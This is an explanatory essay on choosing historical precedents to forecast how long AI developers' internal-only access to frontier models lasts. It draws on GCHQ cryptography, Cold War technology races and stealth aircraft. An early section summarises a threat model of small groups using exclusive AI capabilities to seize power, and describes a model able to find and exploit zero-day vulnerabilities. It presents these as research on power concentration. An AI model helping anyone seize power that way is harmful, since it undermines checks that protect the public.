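# Choosing precedents to forecast how long an insider AI advantage lasts

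## What is being forecast, and why the choice of precedents matters

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, normally use a new model themselves before giving anyone else access, so for a while their staff can do things that outsiders cannot. An *insider AI advantage* is the use of an AI capability by people within a developer, or outsiders they give access to, while others lack an equivalent. A common way to forecast how long such an advantage will last is to look for precedents, past cases in which somebody alone held a powerful capability. Candidates include secret weapons, the American nuclear monopoly, profitable trading strategies, industrial monopolies, earlier AI models, and general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions.

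Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, is a good example because the company published some of the dates. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) on its own in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against a general release. In April it published the model's system card, which reports its tests of the model, and described a release to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity only. Some outside groups, including government organisations, also received the model to evaluate.

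The wait was partly a choice, since Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. The release of a newer model also did not close the gap for good, which shows that one particular advantage can end while insiders as a group stay ahead. By June 2026 Anthropic (2026) had a system card for a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. By August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), staff were using a different, unreleased research version of Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

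AI companies may also stop eventually releasing all their models to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and an argument among staff over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't measure the gap, so its size is hard to judge. Still, a forecaster who assumes that the public gets every model after a few months would overlook the real possibility that some stay internal.

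### Why the length matters

A few weeks of exclusive use is an ordinary part of launching a product, but a long period could affect who holds power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning. If everyone had such systems, different groups could keep one another in check, but Davidson and his colleagues expect access to narrow. Rising training costs would reduce the number of developers, a developer that automates AI research first might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. Within each developer, executives could restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people, and fewer human researchers would need access once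 AI systems do the research. A few people could then have exclusive use of capabilities much stronger than anyone else's.

How worrying an insider AI advantage is depends heavily on how long it lasts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that developers already use models internally months before public release, and they argue that once AI progress accelerates, a delay of months could amount to an enormous gap. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and outsiders get each model *w* months late, insiders are ahead by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*). For illustration, a six-month delay gives a factor of about 1.4 if the doubling time is twelve months, and 8 if it is two months. Estimating the size of the advantage therefore requires both a forecast of the delay in calendar months and an estimate of how fast capability is growing.

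Forethought also says that government centralisation could give one project a lead of many years, and that a frontrunner could extend a temporary advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Competition tends to shorten the lead, since a developer with rivals loses customers if it withholds its best work. A single merged project would not have that reason to share. Forethought's argument therefore allows for a lead of either months or many years, which call for quite different preparations.

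### Inside and outside views

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to forecast from. The *base rate* is how often, or after how long, the outcome occurred in that class. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from those recorded outcomes, while taking the *inside view* means forecasting from a causal account of the particular case, such as who the rivals are, how many chips they own, and how well the developer guards its secrets. Writers have since stretched "outside view" to cover other kinds of reasoning, but only the narrow sense is useful for handling precedents.

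The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the American defence research agency. The report separates singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes the sales of novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called forecasting from the details of the case an "internal approach" and forecasting from the record of similar cases an "external approach".

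The later names come with a story Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’* about a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, estimated that about 40% of such teams had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated the present team a little below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the textbook eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

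Fox already knew the relevant history but had not connected it with his forecast. His answer also included both things a forecast of duration needs, the share of cases that never finished and the range of times for those that did. If he had counted only the finished books, he would have warned the team about the delay but not about the 40% chance of failure.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke. He defends the outside view on the general grounds that it gives a rough idea of the right range *if* the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. That condition is easy to meet for some subjects, such as transport lines, because cities have already built plenty of them. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how planners turned the outside view into a procedure, reference class forecasting, and applied it to a tram line in Edinburgh.

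The duration of an insider AI advantage is harder to forecast than the sales of a novel. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that many forecasting problems are "essentially unique", with little or no information about how similar cases turned out. One of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, and an AI advantage seems closer to that case. As a partial solution, they suggested redefining the quantity being forecast. The costs of development projects in different technologies are hard to compare, but their percentage overruns are easier. Similarly, one might divide the time a follower needed by the time the leader had needed, so that a bomb and a language model could be measured on the same scale.

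Their recommended correction also shows how much hangs on the class. A prediction, they argued, should lie between the average of the class and the value that the forecaster's impression of the case suggests, and closer to the average the less predictable the outcome is. In symbols,

prediction = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*),

where *m* is the class average, *x* the value suggested by the impression, and *r* a number from 0 (the impression is worthless) to 1 (it is a perfect guide). Take a forecaster whose causal account suggests six months and who sets *r* at 0.5. With a class that averages 12 months, the prediction comes out at 9 months. With a class that averages 120 months it comes out at 63, more than five years. The forecaster's knowledge of AI is the same in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically, and the formula in any case gives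 no help in choosing *m*.

### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He observed that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive man of fifty, will live to sixty-one. Statistics for men of fifty give one answer and statistics for consumptives give another. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who identified probability with frequency in a class, named this the *reference class problem* in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule of probability determines which class to use.

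Mythos Preview has a severe version of Smith's problem, because it can be grouped with secret ways of breaking into computers, commercial software that briefly led its rivals, language models in general, and many other things.

Narrowing the class of precedents makes the remaining cases more similar to the one being forecast, but leaves fewer of them. The class could start as all AI models, then be limited to language models, then to those that a developer used internally first, then to those that could find zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems, and finally to those that Anthropic opened to its staff in February 2026. That last class contains only Mythos Preview. Its base rate for an insider advantage lasting more than a year is either 0% or 100%, and forecasters would have to wait a year to learn which, so it can't help them make the forecast.

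Reichenbach saw this and recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice, but it still requires judgment, because someone has to decide how many cases are enough to be reliable. If half the cases in a sample of 100 lasted more than a year, the standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points. In a sample of four it is 25 points, even if the four are typical. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off in forecasting a book's sales. A broad class, such as hardcover novels, gives the best estimate of the distribution but mixes very different books. The author's own earlier books are the closest comparison, but their sales may never have fallen in the range where the new book's will.

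"Narrowest" also does not always pick out one class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 secret military technologies kept their advantage for five years, and 10 of 100 commercial software products did. Five cases are on both lists, and the present case resembles those five. The two totals don't determine the rate among them, which could be 100% or zero, because the totals would be the same whether all five kept their advantage for five years or none did. Reichenbach accepted that the probability calculus cannot determine the rate here, and a forecaster has to find out about the five cases directly.

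Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including those on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. The usual view had long been that it troubled only people who, like Reichenbach, equate probability with frequency. Other versions of these theories avoid the problem, but in his view only by leaving it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide what they do. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, a forecaster can consistently say that an advantage will last six months without giving anyone a reason to plan on it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain the belief.

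Hájek thinks that half of the reference class problem goes away. If every probability is conditional on something, then there is no single true probability that Mythos Preview's advantage lasts a year. P(*T* > 12 months | secret weapons) and P(*T* > 12 months | earlier AI models), where *T* is the duration of the advantage, can differ without contradiction. He concedes that the other half remains, because a person who has to act still needs to know which condition to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics can help when there are many predictions to make at once, but even then it cannot settle the individual case. Someone forecasting the next insider AI advantage has one case to settle, or at most a handful. That forecaster should at least state the class with every base rate and defend the choice of class separately from the arithmetic.

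Forecasters can all have their history right and still disagree widely about how long an insider AI advantage will last, because they start from different precedents. One who starts from earlier frontier models will expect it to last months. One who starts from the nuclear monopoly will expect years, and one who starts from better-kept secrets or slower general-purpose technologies will expect decades.

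A forecaster first defines which event starts an advantage and which event ends it, because otherwise durations from different fields do not measure the same thing. The next step is to collect cases from each class of precedent: secret weapons and codes, the nuclear monopoly, trading edges and industrial monopolies, general-purpose technologies, and the leads of earlier AI models. These records are incomplete because some advantages have not ended and some secrets never came out, so the base rates have to allow for those gaps. After estimating the base rates, the forecaster considers how far a causal account of AI should move the forecast away from the precedents, and finally weighs the classes against one another and states a probability.

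## Fixing when an advantage starts and ends

Someone outside the developer must be able to date the events that start and end an insider AI advantage, or nobody can check the forecast.

### Possible starts and ends

An advantage could start when someone discovers that a system is possible, when a working version exists, or when the holder first uses it. For an AI model, these might be the day a researcher finds a better training method, the day a trained model passes its tests, and the day staff begin working with it. The definition of an insider AI advantage refers to use, so the third event is the natural choice. Anthropic's date for Mythos Preview, February 24, 2026, is a date of first use.

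If a developer doesn't publish when it first used a model, the dates of outside testing can give a rough estimate. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. OpenAI therefore probably had some version of GPT-4 by about then, though the experts may have received it later, and a test version can differ from the released one.

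There are more candidates for the end:

- Outsiders learn that the capability exists.
- One rival matches it.
- It becomes widely available.
- Somebody finds a countermeasure that works. If software makers fixed every flaw that a hacking model could find, the model would lose its value even though nobody else had built one.
- The holder stops using it.

These events can come in almost any order. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview while still withholding it, and the United States revealed the atomic bomb by using it, four years before the Soviet Union tested one.

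Even "widely available" can refer to several dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK. For the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no such delays for publicly released models, but found several models that developers gave only to selected organisations. A forecaster therefore has to say which country's release date counts, and whether release to selected organisations counts as wide availability.

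An announcement can also come well before a release. OpenAI announced its model o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, according to a table of models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Choosing one date over the other changes any duration that starts or ends with o3 by almost four months.

### Three gaps

"The AI lead" can mean at least three things, and each matters for a different reason.

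The gap between insiders and the public lasts from first internal use until the public can use something equivalent. This is the gap to forecast if the concern is that people inside AI companies can do things everyone else can't. It can last even when no company has a monopoly. If two developers each keep an equivalent model to themselves, neither is ahead of the other, but the staff of both are ahead of the public.

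If a forecaster is worried that one organisation could act before any rival could check it, the relevant gap is between the leading developer and the second. That gap also determines how long the leader could pause without losing its place. It is hard to observe because both developers can keep their best models internal.

The gap between closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, and open-weight models is most relevant to misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can copy the model freely and remove its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Network defenders have roughly the length of the gap to prepare.

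Suppose developer A's staff start using a model on January 1, and developer B's staff have an equivalent on April 1. A releases its model to the public on June 1, and an open-weight equivalent appears on October 1. A's staff then have a lead of three months over B's staff and five months over the public. The open-weight model appears four months after A's public release, but nine months after A's staff started using their model.

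Published figures for the third gap usually count from public release. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* does this in reporting an average lag of four months since January 2026. Using that figure as the length of an insider AI advantage leaves out the time when only the developer's staff had the model.

### The GCHQ case

Public-key cryptography allows two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Until the 1970s cryptographers assumed that this was impossible, and armed forces spent heavily on distributing keys. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* how he realised that the two sides needed no shared key if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he wrote a proof that such a system could exist, but GCHQ could not use it because it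 relied on look-up tables far too large to build.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a workable scheme in 1973 and described it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated November 20 of that year. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends their product *N* to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power *N* and sends back the remainder after division by *N*. The recipient can quickly recover the message using *P* and *Q*. An eavesdropper who knows only *N* has to factorise it, which takes far too long for large numbers.

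Academics then made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a working scheme, now called RSA, in a memo of April 4, 1977, and published it in a journal in February 1978. Ellis calls the differences between RSA and Cocks's scheme superficial, since Cocks's is a special case of RSA, so RSA can fairly count as a match. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 16, 1997, when it began putting the papers online.

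The table gives the duration of GCHQ's advantage for each pair of events.

| | Idea public (June 1976) | Working scheme public (April 1977) | Scheme in a journal (February 1978) | Secret origin revealed (December 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Ellis's proof (January 1970)** | 6.4 years | 7.2 years | 8.1 years | 27.9 years |
| **From Cocks's scheme (November 1973)** | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 4.2 years | 24.1 years |

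One well-documented case therefore gives figures from two and a half years to almost twenty-eight. For a forecast about working AI systems, the best figure is 3.4 years, because it runs from GCHQ's first working scheme to the first public one. The equivalent figure for the idea alone is 6.4 years. The 7.2-year figure starts with an idea and ends with a working scheme, so it includes almost four years in which GCHQ had no working scheme.

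The table has no row for first use because GCHQ does not seem to have used the discovery while no one else had it. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, explains that computers of the early 1970s were too slow to run the scheme in a reasonable time. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, also blamed the cost of processing in *Front doors and strong locks* (2016). In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell asks more critically why the agency let the discovery stagnate, when American engineers had RSA inside equipment monitoring a Soviet nuclear test site by 1986. The definition of an insider AI advantage requires use, so by that definition GCHQ's lasted zero years.

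Some of the dates in the table are also less certain than they look. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, invented a method for two people to agree on a key over an open line, and Diffie and Hellman published the same method in November 1976. Williamson's paper on it is dated August 10, 1976, which would make his lead only three months. But Ellis writes that Williamson had the idea much earlier than he wrote it up, and Singh writes that the GCHQ group had all the fundamental ideas by 1975. Dating discoveries by documents alone will sometimes put the start of an advantage years too late.

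The documents came from GCHQ, the agency claiming priority. Campbell quotes Judith Field, a historian of mathematics, who objected that GCHQ would not supply the papers as originally published, so historians could not rule out later changes. In 2016 Hannigan released facsimiles of Ellis's two 1970 papers, but not of Cocks's note, on which the 3.4-year figure depends. Diffie and other leading cryptographers nevertheless accept that Ellis's claim is probably right in substance.

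A rival may also have matched GCHQ in secret. According to Campbell, the director of America's National Security Agency (NSA) claimed in a speech that the NSA had discovered public-key methods "in the early seventies". If that is true, GCHQ may never have had these methods to itself. Nobody has verified the claim, and Campbell thinks the British probably just shared their work with the Americans. Sharing would not have ended the advantage, since the definition includes outsiders whom the holder lets in.

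### Two errors to look for

GCHQ invented public-key cryptography in 1970 and kept it secret until 1997. The secret lasted almost 28 years, but for nearly 21 of them, after the RSA memo, any competent mathematician could have had the same capability. Someone who knows only the dates of invention and disclosure could easily record the whole period as an advantage.

The secrecy continued for reasons that had little to do with any advantage. Singh reports that GCHQ considered publishing in 1984 but dropped the plan when the memoirs of Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. Under that rule, disclosure nearly always comes after the advantage has ended, often by an unknown amount of time.

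The date of disclosure is the easiest to find. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told a public mailing list about GCHQ's first paper on the day it appeared, in a message titled *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997). A rival that matches a capability in secret may leave no public record. A forecaster who builds a list of secret technologies from news reports and declassified files will therefore tend to record the date of disclosure, which is the wrong end date. The forecaster should look separately for when a rival first had the capability.

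The other error is to compare classes that use different endpoints. The time from Cocks's scheme to its disclosure was 24.1 years, about 72 times Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models. The time from the scheme to RSA, which matched it, was 3.4 years, or about 10 times the lag. Most of the apparent contrast between codes and AI models therefore comes from counting to disclosure instead of matching. Even the smaller ratio is imperfect, because Epoch AI counts from public release, and Cocks's scheme was not public while only GCHQ had it. Before comparing two base rates, a forecaster should write down the start and end events behind each one, and either recompute the durations or drop the comparison if the events differ.

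### A question that a third party could score

An AI forecast also needs a criterion for what counts as equivalent. *How far behind are open models?* picks a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, reached several of the same scores on January 20, 2025, so the gap was about 4.3 months. The method leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, so it can understate the lag. Another weakness is that many models have never been evaluated on many of the benchmarks.

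Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, partly solves that problem, but it is less helpful for internal models. Outside organisations usually can't test models they lack access to, and Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician without an index score. The index is also imprecise. Its confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is more than 10 points wide, while the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points. It is safer to name particular benchmarks in advance and use the scores the developer publishes.

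The statement below measures the gap between insiders and the public because outsiders can observe when that gap closes. If a rival matches the model privately, the statement will overstate how long the developer was alone. For the gap between the first and second developers, the end event would be the first documented use of an equivalent model by a rival's staff, which might not become known for years. For a forecast about misuse, the equivalent model would have to be open-weight.

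On the forecast date, the forecaster names a model, M, that a developer uses internally but has not made available to the public, and three benchmarks on which M has a published score and which an independent organisation runs on public models. The forecaster also states the probability that M's insider advantage will last more than 6, 12 and 24 months. The advantage starts on the earliest date on which, according to the developer's published documents, its staff could use M for their work. If the developer publishes no such date, the scorer uses the earliest date on which any public document shows somebody using M, and labels the duration a minimum. The advantage ends on the first day on which any adult in the United States can use, without individual approval, a model that equals or beats M's published scores on at least two of the three benchmarks in the independent organisation's tests.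 That model may come from any developer and may be a public version of M. Announcements, leaks and releases to selected partners do not count. If M's developer permanently stops using M before then, the advantage ends on that day, and the scorer records a withdrawal instead of a match.

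## Secret weapons and codes

Armies and intelligence agencies have often had powerful capabilities that their rivals lacked, and historians can usually date a weapon's first use to the day. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used such cases to help forecast whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would be far enough ahead of the second to dominate the world. That depends partly on how far behind the second project usually is, so he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

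### Bostrom's technology races

| Technology | First country | Second country | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
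| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The lead here is the time from the first country's success to the second's. Bostrom concluded that lags of "a few months to a few years" are typical of strategically important technology projects. That fairly describes the six gaps, but three were four months or less and the other three were at least three years. The median is 20 months, and no race had a gap close to that.

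Bostrom warns that the figures are very approximate and depend on what counts as equivalent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in August 1953, but did not test one that got most of its power from fusion until November 1955. His 36-month gap assumes the later date. With the earlier date, the gap is about 9 months, and the median of all six gaps falls from 20 months to 6.5. The one-month gap between the first two human spaceflights depends just as much on the definition, because Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth and Alan Shepard did not. No American reached orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

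Which country first had an intercontinental missile depends on the definition. Bostrom counts deployed missiles, which puts the United States first, but the Soviet Union flew one over its full range in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did.

The last column of the table suggests that a gap depends more on the rival than on the technology. The United States put a person in space within a month of the Soviet Union, while China took 42 years. Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers considered important, so each leader had a rich rival that was already trying hard. He left out capabilities that nobody else was pursuing, and leads in those might well be longer. His range therefore suits a forecaster who thinks the leading AI developer has a close competitor with similar resources.

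### Other ways for an advantage to end

The cases below ended in different ways. Each runs from the first known use to the best available date for when others matched it. They are illustrations, not a sample, so their average would be meaningless.

| Capability | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain uses it, September 1915 | 5 months |
| Tanks | Britain, September 1916 | Germany uses its own, March 1918 | 18 months |
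| HMS Dreadnought | Britain, December 1906 | Germany's *Nassau* enters service, October 1909 | 2.8 years |
| Ultra | Britain, January 1940 | War in Europe ends, May 1945 | 5.3 years, never matched |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Academics publish it, 1990 | About 16 years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China's J-20 enters service, 2017 | About 34 years, perhaps not yet matched |

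Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, and Britain used it against Germany at the Battle of Loos five months later. The Allies had handed out crude masks well before that, so a countermeasure removed much of the German advantage before anyone copied the weapon.

Another complication is that a rival can match an invention but produce far less of it. Germany sent its own tank, the A7V, into battle 18 months after the first British tanks, but it built only about twenty, while Britain and France built thousands. An AI developer could be in the same position if it trained a model as capable as the leader's but had too few chips to run many copies.

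HMS Dreadnought was a British battleship with heavy guns of a single size and steam turbines that made it unusually fast. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) estimate that it had the firepower of two or three older battleships and that Germany took three to five years to respond. The German battleship *Nassau* appeared slightly sooner but still had the older type of engine, and German firms did not produce good turbines of their own until about 1910 or 1911.

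Ultra was intelligence that the British obtained by deciphering German messages, many of them encrypted on a machine called Enigma. In February 1942 the German navy gave its U-boats a new version of the machine with a fourth rotor, and British codebreakers could not read the U-boats' messages again until December. The British lost an important part of their advantage for those ten months, although no rival had matched or even discovered it. German codebreakers read some Allied codes but never broke the Allies' best cipher machines. The public learned about Ultra in 1974, so measuring the advantage up to its disclosure would give a duration of 34 years instead of five.

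The longest lead in codebreaking with a reasonably clear end involves the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 and the American government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and IBM's other designers already knew about *differential cryptanalysis*. In this attack, the codebreaker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher repeatedly mixes each message with a secret key *k* using an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕. For two pieces of text *a* and *b*,

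(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The cipher then scrambles the result with fixed tables, and some differences are more likely than others to come out. By following the likely ones through all sixteen rounds of the cipher, the codebreaker can eventually work out the key.

IBM kept the method quiet after discussions with the NSA. It worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened America's lead in cryptography. Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed.

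The 1974 date comes from Coppersmith, who had an interest in defending his cipher, DES. Biham and Shamir report his claim in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* but do not independently confirm it. The cipher itself is better evidence that its designers knew about the attack. Breaking DES with differential cryptanalysis takes more than 10¹⁴ chosen messages, and such resistance would be a remarkable accident if they had not known. DES was public from 1977, so even a sceptic should accept a lead of about 13 years. The lead may have been longer than 16 years, since Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first knew.

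### What separates short leads from long ones

Some weapons reveal how they work as soon as somebody uses them. Soldiers at Ypres could see and smell the chlorine, and the Germans could capture British tanks. Bostrom adds that just showing an invention is feasible encourages others to develop it. A codebreaker can hide a success for much longer, but only by using it carefully. Britain used deciphered messages to warn Stalin that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union, but didn't explain how it knew. Bostrom gives this secrecy as part of the reason Stalin did not believe the warning.

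IBM had an easier time keeping its secret because it used the secret to build a stronger cipher. Outsiders could study every detail of DES. IBM was hiding the reason for the cipher's strength, but many outsiders suspected it was hiding a deliberate weakness. An AI developer that uses a model only for its own research could also reveal very little, even if it published some of the results.

Copying may also require factories that the rival doesn't have. Mustard gas, which Germany first used in July 1917, is a good comparison with chlorine because the same countries were fighting and the principle was just as obvious, but mustard gas was much harder to manufacture. France did not fire its own until June 1918, 11 months later, and Britain did not until September. Germany's lead with chlorine had lasted five months. Gilli and Gilli describe a more extreme case. Soviet spies learned how the US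 Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to make them, so the information was of little use by itself.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer than any of the First World War weapons, even though it needed no factory. Few people outside governments and IBM were studying ciphers seriously in the 1970s. When more academics took up the subject, they found the technique quickly. According to Coppersmith, Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Biham and Shamir began investigating the same year, and Murphy published in 1990. The long lead seems to have depended more on a shortage of competitors than on the difficulty of the idea. GCHQ had a working scheme for public-key cryptography for only 3.4 years before academics matched it.

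A rival can also know about an idea and decide not to pursue it. The German navy had heard of the all-big-gun battleship by 1903, but its shipyards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed more capable ships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet. Germany could have responded sooner, so some of Britain's lead came from German politics rather than British secrecy or skill.

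A forecaster can check each of these conditions separately for a new AI capability. If rivals can see the capability, can afford to copy it and are already working on it, it belongs with chlorine and the satellite. The hardest cases, such as stealth, meet some of the conditions but not others.

### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar that defenders struggle to detect them. Little about the principle was secret. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), by Gilli and Gilli, recounts that in 1962 a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections. In the 1990s the United States lost an F-117, its first operational stealth aircraft, over Serbia, and Russia and China examined it extensively. China then spent years trying to get more of the technology through espionage. Yet in 2019 the Gillis still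 considered the United States unrivalled in stealth.

Gilli and Gilli think that advanced weapons have become too complex to copy easily. They argue that this growing complexity has cancelled out the benefit imitators get from better communications. Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view of the long run. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and he argues that gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed since then because knowledge spreads faster.

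A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also become very small. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. An imitator therefore needs its own specialised laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers before it can use stolen plans.

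Much of the necessary knowledge is also *tacit*: people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. In one of the Gillises' examples, the US Navy could not reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads because the original staff had left and kept few records. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. In a large project, the knowledge is also spread across thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one defector could have taken only a fraction of the know-how to a rival.

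One test of the theory compares Germany's imitation of the Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany caught up in three to five years, while China's fighter was still inferior after twenty, even though China seemed to have the easier task. China's military spending had grown by 920% since 1991, while Germany's had only doubled, and China had much better access to foreign technology.

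Those figures are not fully comparable because they start from different events. The German figure starts in 1906, when Britain put the Dreadnought into service, while the Chinese figure starts in the late 1990s, when China began its own programme, several years before the F-22 entered service in 2005. If both start when the leader's weapon entered service, China had been behind for about 13 years when the Gillis wrote. That is still much longer than Germany took, but the difference is smaller.

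Two cases also cannot isolate the effect of complexity. Robert Farley, a political scientist, pointed out that the Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. The Gillis quote this objection in The Diplomat. If he is right, the contrast may be between two kinds of invention rather than two periods. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley added that many of the weapons governments worry about, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, are considerably easier to master. Bostrom's races also fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. Rockets that could carry people into space were among the most complex machines of their time, yet the second country was only a month behind.

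By September 2025 China had at least 300 J-20s, a stealth fighter fleet second only to America's, according to Defence Blog's *China closes gap with U.S. in fifth-gen fighter race*. The F-22's lead lasted about 12 years if matching it means having a modern stealth fighter in service, but it may still be running if matching means equal quality. Janes, reporting on the Pentagon's annual assessment of December 2024, noted that China had still not reached the American level of technology. The two aircraft have never fought each other, whereas British and German battleships fought at Jutland in 1916 and hit their targets at almost the same rate.

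China might also catch up by developing the next generation of fighters. Air Data News reports that China began flight tests of two more advanced fighters in December 2024, and that the Pentagon expects such aircraft in service by 2035. Better radar may reduce the value of older fighters anyway. The Gillis accept in War on the Rocks that radar and signal processing have already eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft.

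Stealth therefore supports the claim that a lead can last for decades after the principle is public if manufacturing is difficult enough, but it does not show that such leads are normal for modern technology.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Almost all of these advantages belonged to states that were at war or preparing for it. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Katja Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used its early atomic bombs to dominate the world, but thought any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. The scientists who built the bomb worked for the army, which answered to the government, so they did not have it to themselves. In none of the cases did a few people in a company keep a capability from everyone, including their own government. IBM comes closest, but the NSA knew its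 secret.

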